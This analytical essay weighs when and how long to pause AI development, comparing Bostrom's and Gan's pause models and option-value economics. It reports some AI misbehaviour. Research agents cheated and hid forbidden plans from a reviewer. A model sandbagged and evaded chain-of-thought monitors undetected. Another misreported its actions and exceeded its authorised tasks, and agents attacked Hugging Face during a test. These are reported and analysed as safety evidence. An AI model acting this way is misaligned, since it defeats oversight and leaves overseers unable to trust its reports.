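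Yudkowsky was thinking of a theory that would keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrote itself. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on neural networks. Many people can run these at once, and more computing power helps, so D is probably a smaller share of the work than he supposed. The serial argument still applies to problems that nobody knows how to turn into experiments, such as how people can check the work of a system that understands it better than they do.

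Capability research may also involve steps that have to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sketches what might happen after AI takes over AI research. In this sketch, progress explodes if many copies of a system can work side by side without limit. A mild limit slows the explosion and a hard one prevents it. Epoch AI adds that each copy could get better at research, developing good judgement about what to try much faster than people do. Such a system might get through a chain of safety discoveries that would take people 20 years in far less time.

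### Learning that needs strong systems

The opposing view is that safety researchers learn mostly by studying powerful AI, so they cannot learn much before it exists. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, says the company's ability to do safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". It says the company could lose that access by running short of computing power, botching a training run or failing to switch to a new method.

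This argument has some merit. Nobody could have studied how hundreds of AI agents organise an unauthorised attack until agents were capable of one, and a method for catching deception is hard to test on a system too simple to deceive. If most safety learning depends on more capable systems in this way, researchers will soon run out of things to learn during a pause at today's level of capability, and r will fall towards zero.

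But the passage in *The Checklist* is about one company's place in a race. Anthropic would lose access to the strongest systems if it slowed down alone, because others would own them. If every company slowed down together, Anthropic's researchers would still be working on the strongest systems and would have more time with each one. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to find the argument convincing, because it sells frontier models.

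The pause at OpenAI this summer gives some idea of what people can do to improve safety without a stronger model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. It also held back a large training run until 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place. This work was incomplete, since in late September OpenAI announced that it would temporarily halt training of its top models on tasks that involve external tools.

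### What the evidence of 2026 shows about the pace

In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether AI models that already help build their successors could also help people make those successors safe. The most encouraging evidence so far that they can comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obedience to hidden instructions.

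For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and saw how far its score had moved towards perfect. The agents could read about each other's attempts, but they were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or see the test questions. The researchers then tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never been told about, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

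The agents' methods worked for all ten faults on the hidden benchmark, and nearly always in the conversations. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for each, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

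The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Another 30 runs began from a human idea and did no better than runs where the agents chose their own direction, a result that is harder to attribute to an unfair comparison. As a side effect, the models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by around ten points in five, and the check for side effects was too coarse to reject drops of that size.

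A further test was closer to what a transition would require, because a weaker system had to make a stronger one safer. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The early version reached an alignment score of 65 percent with only about 2,400 training examples. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent.

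About 2.4 percent of the attempts involved cheating, mostly by re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score. The agents sometimes tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts, but an agent more determined to cheat might succeed. The main experiment also included only faults that already had a good test. Chen and colleagues warn that serious faults may show up only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. They conclude that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

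In September, OpenAI reported mixed results on monitoring GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it has widely released. Astra writes out a chain of thought as it works, which monitors check for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes there better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. However, OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden inside innocent-looking text.

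The same document calls Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the system that raises the flags relies partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra's chain of thought revealing less. OpenAI responds that the evasion appeared largely in tests that asked for it, and that Astra respected security boundaries better across its evaluations as a whole.

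Safety methods can also stop working when designs change. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's use of "looped Transformers", in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They were less worried about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Years of work on monitoring chains of thought would then be much less useful, so r, in Binder's terms, can be negative for a while.

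OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model did not always report its actions truthfully, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also scored lower than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

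The model had improved in one respect. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on its reduced "laziness", meaning that it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. A system that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it may also be more likely to get around obstacles that people put there on purpose. That connection is a guess, though Jain did say that safety work always involves a trade-off. The tests caught the problem before release, but they also show that a newer model is not automatically safer.

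### Why nobody has measured r

Measuring r would require knowing the probability that launching a superintelligence ends in catastrophe, for launches on two different dates. Nobody has launched one, and the outcome of a single launch would not be enough to determine the probability. All the results above concern how often existing models misbehave in tests.

Estimating r from those results takes several steps that nobody can check. If launch risk moved in proportion to the flags in OpenAI's simulation, it would have halved between Sol and Astra, and the next model's lower safety scores would suggest that it rose again within weeks. Neither change is believable. Each new model differs from the last in capability as well as in safety training, so its scores reflect both progress in making a given system safe and the added difficulty of a stronger system. The tests also cover only the faults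 that people already know how to look for. If the remaining danger lies in a fault that has no test, closing 85 percent of the gap on deception might leave p almost unchanged.

The evidence shows that safety progress on well-defined faults can move faster than human thought, since AI agents made some of it in hours. It also shows that safety doesn't improve steadily with every month that passes.

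### If progress depends on effort or capability

Under Binder's rule, p falls as time passes, regardless of who is working or on what. If p instead fell with the total amount of safety work, and governments doubled that amount, r would rise from 10 to 20 percent a year. With s at 0.1 percent, a ten-year delay would then leave a total risk of 3.7 percent, slightly below the 3.9 percent left by a 30-year delay at the original level of effort. More funding can therefore substitute for a longer delay if the work can be divided among more people. If safety work stopped during the delay, ten years would raise the total risk from 20 percent to 20.8 percent.

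Research effort may also become much cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors it used for training. That makes it possible to buy a lot of research on faults for which good tests exist, but less where a human has to judge the quality of the research.

The answer changes again if safety depends on which systems researchers have been able to study. Suppose that by studying today's systems, researchers can bring the launch risk from 20 percent down towards 10 percent, but no further. With r at 10 percent for the part that can still fall and s at 0.1 percent, they do best to wait about 24 years, for a total risk of 13 percent. Suppose also that building a stronger system, short of superintelligence, would carry a 3 percent risk of catastrophe but let them bring the launch risk from 20 percent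 down towards 2 percent. Building it and then waiting would lower the total risk to 8.6 percent. If building it carried more than about an 8 percent risk, they would do better to keep studying today's systems. At which stage to wait is a separate problem, because r may differ greatly from one stage to the next.

To learn from a system, people need to build it and then study it for some months. GPT-6.1 Astra had to exist before anybody could discover that it overstepped its instructions, and fixing that will take further work on the same model or a similar one. If people learned everything from a system as soon as they built it, speed would not affect the launch risk, and the shorter transition would be safer.

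AI researchers might supply much of that work, in which case r rises as AI becomes more capable. Suppose a stretch of development would take ten years at today's pace and end in a launch, but automation makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast. The fast transition then takes one year and includes five years' worth of safety progress, so its launch risk is 12.1 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for the slow one. At a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, the slow transition is safer, with a total risk of 8.3 percent compared with 12.2 percent. The fast one becomes safer only if state risk exceeds about 0.6 percent a year, roughly seven times Ord's estimate for everything except AI.

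## Where along the path is a pause worth most?

If the world can pause AI development for only a year or two, it could do so early, while AI systems are still fairly weak, or late, once researchers have the system they intend to launch and can study it directly. Bostrom favours the late pause, whereas Gan finds that an early one usually removes more risk. They use similar mathematics but make different assumptions about when safety research is most productive and how dangerous it is to keep a powerful system during that research.

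### Surgery and the cost of waiting

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The disease is unlikely to kill the patient on any given day, but the risk accumulates. A bypass operation carries a much higher risk on the day it is done, but success would bring many more years of life. It can make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not for so long that the disease kills the patient first.

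The 97 percent threshold in his simplest calculation depends on a successful launch raising life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If superintelligence raised it only to 60 years, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

The best launch date depends much less on the size of the prize. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after a successful one, and r the rate of safety progress. Average life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when its risk has fallen to

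p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and the risk falling by 10 percent a year, this is 18.6 percent. It would be only 19.2 percent even if a successful launch abolished death. People lose the same long life whether they die before the launch or because of it, so the length of that life nearly cancels out. The formula is close to Binder's rule, with individual deaths in place of existential risk.

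If the launch risk is 20 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the best delay. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90 percent a year, because the safety work is soon done, and zero if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

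He also varies how people value their lives. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay disappears. If, in addition to both, people dislike gambling with their lifespans, the delay is 1.1 years.

### Safety research on the finished system

Bostrom first assumes that people could launch at any time and that safety improves at a constant rate. He then drops both assumptions and divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy. In Phase 2 the developers have the system but hold it back. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then probe the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easy problems.

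In Bostrom's scenarios, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2 and 25 percent a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent for five years, and to 2 percent after that. A risk of 20 percent at the start of Phase 2 would fall to 13.9 percent after 3.6 months and 10.5 percent a year later. At 5 percent a year, five more years of work would reduce it only to 8.1 percent.

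The table gives the best pause, counted from when AGI is ready, in four of his eight scenarios. The percentages along the top are the risk of launching today, before any of this safety work.

| Time until AGI is ready, and yearly safety progress until then | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years, 5% a year | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
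| 10 years, 5% a year | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years, 10% a year | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. The table therefore supports stopping work and launching once learning slows, but it is not independent evidence that this happens after months rather than decades. The durations are guesses, because nobody has studied a finished AGI.

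Bostrom finds that people should often shorten Phase 1 too, if they can. In the second row, with a 20 percent risk today, people now alive would do best to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come about four and a half years sooner than originally scheduled, but the risk would be 10.5 percent instead of 9.4 percent. Judged by existential risk alone, the earlier launch is worth the extra risk only if other dangers add more than about 0.26 percent a year, roughly three times Ord's estimate for everything except AI.

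Bostrom also considers what happens if the ordinary death rate changes once AGI is nearly ready. He thinks a sudden change would probably be a rise, since new weapons could spread quickly while new medicines would need clinical trials. If the death rate doubled, the 1.3-year pause in the first row for a 20 percent risk would shrink to under seven months. A medical breakthrough would lengthen the pause. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most of them would live to see it.

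He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AI development should move quickly at first and slow down in the final stage.

### Letting test results decide

A fixed pause can be too long if the system is safe and too short if it is dangerous, so Bostrom also works out a policy in which developers use test results to decide whether to launch or keep waiting. At the start of Phase 2, they consider the risk of launching their system equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk has a 30 percent chance of failing a test.

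The developers' initial estimate of the risk is 50 percent, the average across the seven possibilities. A single test would raise it to about 80 percent if the system failed and lower it to about 20 percent if the system passed. A few such tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the average pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average launch risk from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Both changes raise expected welfare for people now alive, but the second makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Using test results to decide when to launch is therefore safer only if the standard for launching is strict enough.

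As Bostrom points out, tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. OpenAI did this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests must also be hard to cheat on. In Bostrom's model the most dangerous systems fail most often, but a real system might behave well until its developers launch it. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without being detected. If dangerous systems could pass at will, developers would learn very little from a series of good results.

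### Objections to counting only existing people

All these dates come from a person-affecting view. In a preface to the forum version, Bostrom says he had also planned to look for the date that minimises existential risk. The paper was already long, so he left that for future work that "might never get done". He adds that the paper alone can't show which date would be best all things considered.

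Much of the criticism was about this assumption. Some readers thought it settled the answer in advance, because if only existing people count, and only superintelligence can save them from ageing, they should obviously gamble on it. Others said that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and also want their children to flourish and humanity to continue.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live thousands of years from now, and that his earlier papers, which counted future generations, were even further from how governments behave. That is a good defence of studying the view, but it doesn't make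 the resulting dates a guide to safety.

The short recommended delays depend on giving later generations almost no weight. One reader recalculated the best delay on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. When the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this assumption lengthens the best delay from about eight months to almost 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6 percent to 6.4 percent.

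Readers also objected that Bostrom had left out cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and given medical research on ageing too small a role. He agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but doubted that many people would choose cryonics. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, which he considered another reason to pause late.

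Some readers also objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome. A system that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. That would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, and a calculation based on years of life would not count it. One reader made a weaker objection, that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary and a much larger one would favour an immediate launch in nearly every case. But the threshold of 19.2 percent shows that even an infinite lifespan hardly changes the best date.

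Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for acceleration. He is right about Phase 1, which Bostrom would often shorten. But in Phase 2, Bostrom usually recommends more delay than a company in a race would choose.

### The same pause judged by existential risk

We can use Bostrom's schedule of safety progress without adopting his ethics. Suppose again that AGI is five years away, that a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, and that this risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI is ready. The launch risk is then 15.5 percent at the start of Phase 2. For people who care about their own lifespans, the best pause is about nine months. The table compares that pause with the one that minimises the total probability of catastrophe from the start of Phase 2, assuming that a successful launch ends all other existential risk.

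| State risk during the pause, per year | Total risk with a nine-month pause | Safest pause | Total risk with the safest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 9.4% | 31 years | 6.2% |
| 0.2% | 9.5% | 6.3 years | 7.4% |
| 1% | 10.1% | 1.3 years | 9.3% |

At Ord's rate of 0.08 percent a year, the safest pause is about 40 times as long as the one that is best for people now alive. But most of the benefit comes early. A pause of 6.3 years would cut the total risk to 6.7 percent, and the remaining 25 years would reduce it by only another half a percentage point. A government that wanted to minimise existential risk could therefore follow Bostrom's advice on where to pause but not on how long.

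The safest pause is much shorter if the unreleased system is a danger. At a state risk of 1 percent a year, the safest pause lasts 1.3 years. Ord's estimate covers all sources of risk except AI, so it leaves out the chance that the finished system is stolen or escapes. Gan's model includes the danger of keeping a system while safety work continues.

### An early pause while computing power grows

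Gan's full-speed scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. He takes that probability from the AI Futures Project. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end, and three quarters of the cumulative risk comes in the last three months.

To isolate the effect of timing, Gan supposes that safety research achieves nothing. The company therefore learns nothing from a pause and keeps a dangerous model for longer. But it passes through the later, more dangerous levels of capability more quickly after the pause, because Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months whether or not anybody uses it for capability research. After a 12-month pause the company has four times as much, which in his model makes research twice as fast. Development then takes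 about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the end of the transition by only 5.2 months.

The change in cumulative risk is therefore

state risk added while waiting − state risk saved by moving faster afterwards.

A 12-month pause at the start, at a state hazard of 0.00235 per month, adds 0.0282 to cumulative risk. The faster passage afterwards reduces it by 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 70.3 percent.

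If the pause begins later, the company waits with a more dangerous model. The table applies Gan's formula to four starting dates.

| Start of a 12-month pause | Monthly state hazard of the model the company keeps | X added | X saved | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70.3% |
| Month 6 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70.1% |
| Month 12.8 | 0.022 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 75% |
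| Month 15 | 0.051 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 82.7% |

By month 12.8, the model is more than nine times as hazardous as the one at the start, and the risk of keeping it for a year cancels the benefit of moving faster later. A pause that begins after that raises the total risk. The exact month depends on Gan's illustrative numbers, but whenever the danger from a model rises steeply with its capability, a pause in which people learn nothing does less harm when the model is weak.

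### Compute overhang

Other writers fear the extra computing power that makes Gan's early pause look useful. Unused computing power that builds up during a pause, called a compute overhang, allows a sudden jump in capability afterwards. Bostrom lists this overhang among the ways a pause can backfire, and adds that better algorithms could build up in the same way. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

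This worry predates both models. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. An early start would leave less spare computing power for a sudden jump, and slow improvement would give people time to learn about safety from real systems and adapt to them.

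The argument was stronger when people did nearly all AI research themselves. Once AI systems do much of the work, progress can become sudden even if nobody pauses. In Gan's full-speed scenario, which has no pause, research becomes 28 times as fast in 18 months. The company in that scenario also uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, and diverting that share to capability research would immediately speed the research up by almost 40 percent. Starting early therefore doesn't ensure that the last stretch will be gradual. And if companies respond to success by buying more chips, any later pause will produce a larger overhang.

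Whether an overhang raises the total risk depends on the speed exponent, ζ. Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed (a ζ of 1), so the faster passage after a pause reduces state risk without adding step risk. He acknowledges that the result could reverse if moving faster made each step more dangerous. If ζ is 2 and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, his 12-month pause at the start would raise the probability of catastrophe to about 78 percent. The pause raises the total risk unless ζ is below about 1.6.

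The difference is larger after a longer pause. If computing power kept doubling every six months during a five-year pause, the company would have about 1,000 times as much as it had at the start and could complete the whole transition in about a month. Still assuming no safety learning, the probability of catastrophe would be about 59 percent with ζ at 1 and above 99.9 percent with ζ at 2. These numbers aren't forecasts, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train new models. Anyone who claims that a long pause followed by a sprint would be safe still has to explain why a one-month transition would be no more dangerous, step for step, than an 18-month one.

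After a 12-month pause, Gan's company can also choose not to sprint. It has four times as much computing power as before, so it can follow its original 18-month path with one eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest can go to customers or safety research. Each step then carries the same hazard as before, whatever the value of ζ. But the pause no longer shortens the time spent at dangerous levels, so it reduces risk only if people learn something useful.

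### When safety research does work

Gan then assumes that safety research works and that development resumes at its original pace. A short pause reduces total risk if

m × A > w,

where m is the proportional fall in all later hazards that a month of safety research achieves, A is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the model that the company keeps while it waits. At the start of the scenario, m is about 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces cumulative risk by 0.117. As development continues, less of the danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce, and the model becomes more hazardous to keep. At the usual level of safety research, a pause stops being worthwhile after month 15.9.

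A full year's pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. No later start does better. The same holds for useless research, but here the reason is that early knowledge protects people at every later stage.

Gan also tests Bostrom's idea that researchers learn more from stronger systems. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to start the pause is still the beginning. If productivity stays constant but half of what researchers learn becomes useless as models change, the best time moves only to month 2.1. If both happen, the best time is month 9.2, and the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the beginning.

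On these numbers, pausing too early loses about three percentage points even when conditions favour waiting, while keeping a dangerous model late in the transition can lose much more. If nobody knows how quickly safety knowledge becomes obsolete, this difference is a reason to err towards pausing early. That reason would be weaker if stronger systems made safety research 30 times as productive instead of three, or if almost nothing carried over from one generation of models to the next.

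### Risk ceilings and deadlines

A regulator could also cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe, which Gan calls a risk ceiling, and let that cap determine when development slows. He compares it with a development deadline, which limits how late each level of capability may arrive so that a rival country doesn't take the lead. In his scenario, the ceiling is about 0.049 a month for three leading companies combined, and the deadline allows 12 months of delay.

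If safety research goes badly, a pause of fixed length still ends on schedule, so the danger is greater, whereas a ceiling makes the delay longer. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling requires a delay of 12 months if research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

It may be impossible to stay under the hazard ceiling without exceeding the 12 months of permitted delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve its hazard 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. The work would therefore take 17.2 months of the 30 available (18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay). If research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30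 months, and no policy could meet both limits.

In one policy he tests, the company spends the first year on safety research alone, then follows the original path of development and puts all its spare computing power into more safety research. He shows that this policy succeeds if productivity is at least 69 percent of his assumed value. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing until development is complete, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received from the services. Between 57 and 69 percent, he doesn't know whether any policy would work. A regulator who promised both a ceiling and a deadline today would be relying on a level of productivity that nobody has measured.

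A ceiling can also require a pause at a time that doesn't minimise total risk. At full speed, the company exceeds Gan's ceiling from month 13.1, and no later pause can undo that. If the ceiling is loosened to 0.15 a month, and research becomes more productive while old knowledge fades, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy both rules. An earlier pause wouldn't produce enough lasting knowledge to keep the final models under the ceiling. The best allowed pause leaves a total risk of 32 percent, while a pause at month 9.2 would leave 27 percent. The monthly limit rules out the safer pause because it doesn't depend on how long people are exposed.

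### Why the two accounts favour different moments

The two models differ greatly on how much harm a delay before AGI does. In Bostrom's model, people die at the same rate in Phase 1 as in Phase 2, so a limited delay should come in whichever phase safety research is fastest. Gan counts only the risk of catastrophe, and in his model early AI systems add very little of it each month, so waiting at that stage does little harm even if researchers learn slowly.

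The two models also differ on when the risk arises. In Bostrom's, all the AI risk comes at launch, so developers can approach AGI safely at any speed. In Gan's, every increase in capability carries some risk, so a company that waits until the end to pause has already taken most of that risk without the protection that earlier research would have given it.

The value of a pause depends most on the hazard of keeping a finished system. Bostrom's model can represent a more dangerous world in Phase 2 by raising the death rate, but it assumes that the system itself cannot cause an existential catastrophe until its developers launch it. At the end of Gan's scenario, the state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month. Keeping that system for 3.6 months would carry a risk of more than 80 percent, even if safety work reduced the hazard as quickly as Bostrom expects at that stage. A pause at that point makes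 sense only if developers can study the system without giving it a chance to act.

Late safety work looks more valuable if the danger continues after the most capable system exists. Gan's main scenario excludes risk after that point. When he includes it, knowledge gained near the end protects people long afterwards, so a late delay can be worthwhile.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it appears, because Bostrom declines to define AGI precisely. If it means a system that can automate software engineering, his pause just after AGI coincides with the start of Gan's scenario, and both models favour stopping there. If it means a system that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, Bostrom would pause at the point where keeping the system is most dangerous in Gan's model. The incidents of 2026 support pausing at the earlier point. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking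 a test, so a system can do harm before its developers release it.

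## What does irreversibility imply for the pace?

Gan and Bostrom value a pause mostly for the safety work people do during it. People can also learn during a pause how dangerous a launch would be before anybody commits to it. They can usually still launch after waiting, but they cannot undo the launch of a hostile superintelligence. In 1974, two papers by economists showed that this difference makes waiting worth more than it first appears.

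### The value of waiting for information

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a government could preserve or permanently develop. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average choose the irreversible act too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

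Suppose that a government can build over a forest now or in ten years. Building now brings a benefit of 10 in the first decade. After that, the buildings will turn out to be worth either 100 more than the forest or 80 less, with equal probability. The expected value of building now is 10 + 50 − 40, or 20. In an ordinary comparison, waiting is the same gamble without the first decade's benefit, so it is worth 10 and the government builds now. But suppose that research will show by the end of the decade which case holds. If the government waits, it will build only in the good case, so the expected value of waiting is 50. The ordinary comparison undervalues waiting by 40, the average loss the government avoids because it can still decide not to build.

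This is the option value of waiting. Economists often call it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It isn't enough by itself to justify a delay. If the first decade's benefit were 60 instead of 10, building at once would be worth 70 and waiting only 50. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, made this point in reply to an economist who, in their view, had confused the option value, which is always positive, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative. Anyone who argues that AI companies should wait simply because a launch is irreversible makes a similar mistake.

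The original result holds for choices that are all or nothing, or whose benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development, but it can fail for other choices. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the result holds more widely than economists had thought, but not when people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary over time. Launching a superintelligence is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the original result applies fairly well.

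### A launch of unknown danger

Suppose that launching a superintelligence carries a risk of either 5 percent or 50 percent, with each equally likely. State risk is 1 percent a year. One year of study would reveal which launch risk is correct, and ten further years of safety work would cut the 50 percent risk to 20 percent. To keep the example simple, safety work doesn't change the 5 percent risk. The table gives the chance of survival under four plans.

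| Plan | If the launch risk is 5% | If the launch risk is 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 95.0% | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| Wait a year, learn nothing and launch | 94.1% | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| Do ten years of safety work without the study, then launch | 86.0% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Study for a year, launch if the risk is 5%, otherwise do ten years of safety work first | 94.1% | 71.7% | 82.9% |

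Studying first raises the chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points compared with an immediate launch. The safety work would add 6.7 points even if nobody knew which case held. Knowing which case holds adds another 3.7 points, because a safe system can then be launched without waiting through ten years of state risk.

The study helps only if it produces information, because a year spent learning nothing lowers the chance of survival from 72.5 to 71.8 percent. An inaccurate study also loses much of its value. If it gave the right answer only 80 percent of the time, the last plan would give a 79.7 percent chance of survival, hardly better than ten years of safety work without any study. Below about 76 percent accuracy, the study would not be worth the year it takes.

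The people in charge must also be willing to act on bad news. If a company would launch regardless of the study's findings, perhaps because it feared that a rival would launch first, the chance of survival would be 71.8 percent however good the study was. The same condition applies to Bostrom's policy of letting safety tests decide the launch date.

Finally, waiting must not be too dangerous. The last plan beats an immediate launch as long as state risk is below about 3.7 percent a year. That is more than 40 times Ord's estimate of the risk from everything except AI, so ordinary background dangers are far too small to cancel the value of the information. But keeping a finished system that is as hazardous as Gan's most capable one would cancel it.

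### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

The forest and launch examples each involve a single decision. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might prove harmful. In their model, each industry can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster will eventually reveal this, and some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back.

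An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output from doing so in a given year exceeds

μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly chance that the harm appears if the technology is harmful, η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back, and L is the total loss if it can't. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The least vulnerable industries therefore adopt first, and the most vulnerable wait until people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, reaching every industry after about 40 years.

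That assumes output from the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year. If it grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that damage rises with the power of the technology. The other is that when growth is faster, a short delay loses a smaller share of the value of all future output. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future output by 4 percent a year, so one year's output is about 1.4 percent of that value at 2.6 percent growth, but only 0.2 percent at 3.8 percent growth.

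This second reason applies to delaying the use of a technology that keeps improving in the meantime. Delaying the improvement itself by a year would make every later benefit arrive a year late. At a 4 percent discount rate, that would reduce the total value by about 4 percent, however fast the technology grew. The model therefore supports a slow rollout of AI more than it supports slow development.

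Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. Taxes can correct this if they reflect the danger in each industry. A government that can't set separate taxes can help by barring the technology from the most vulnerable industries until the danger looks small.

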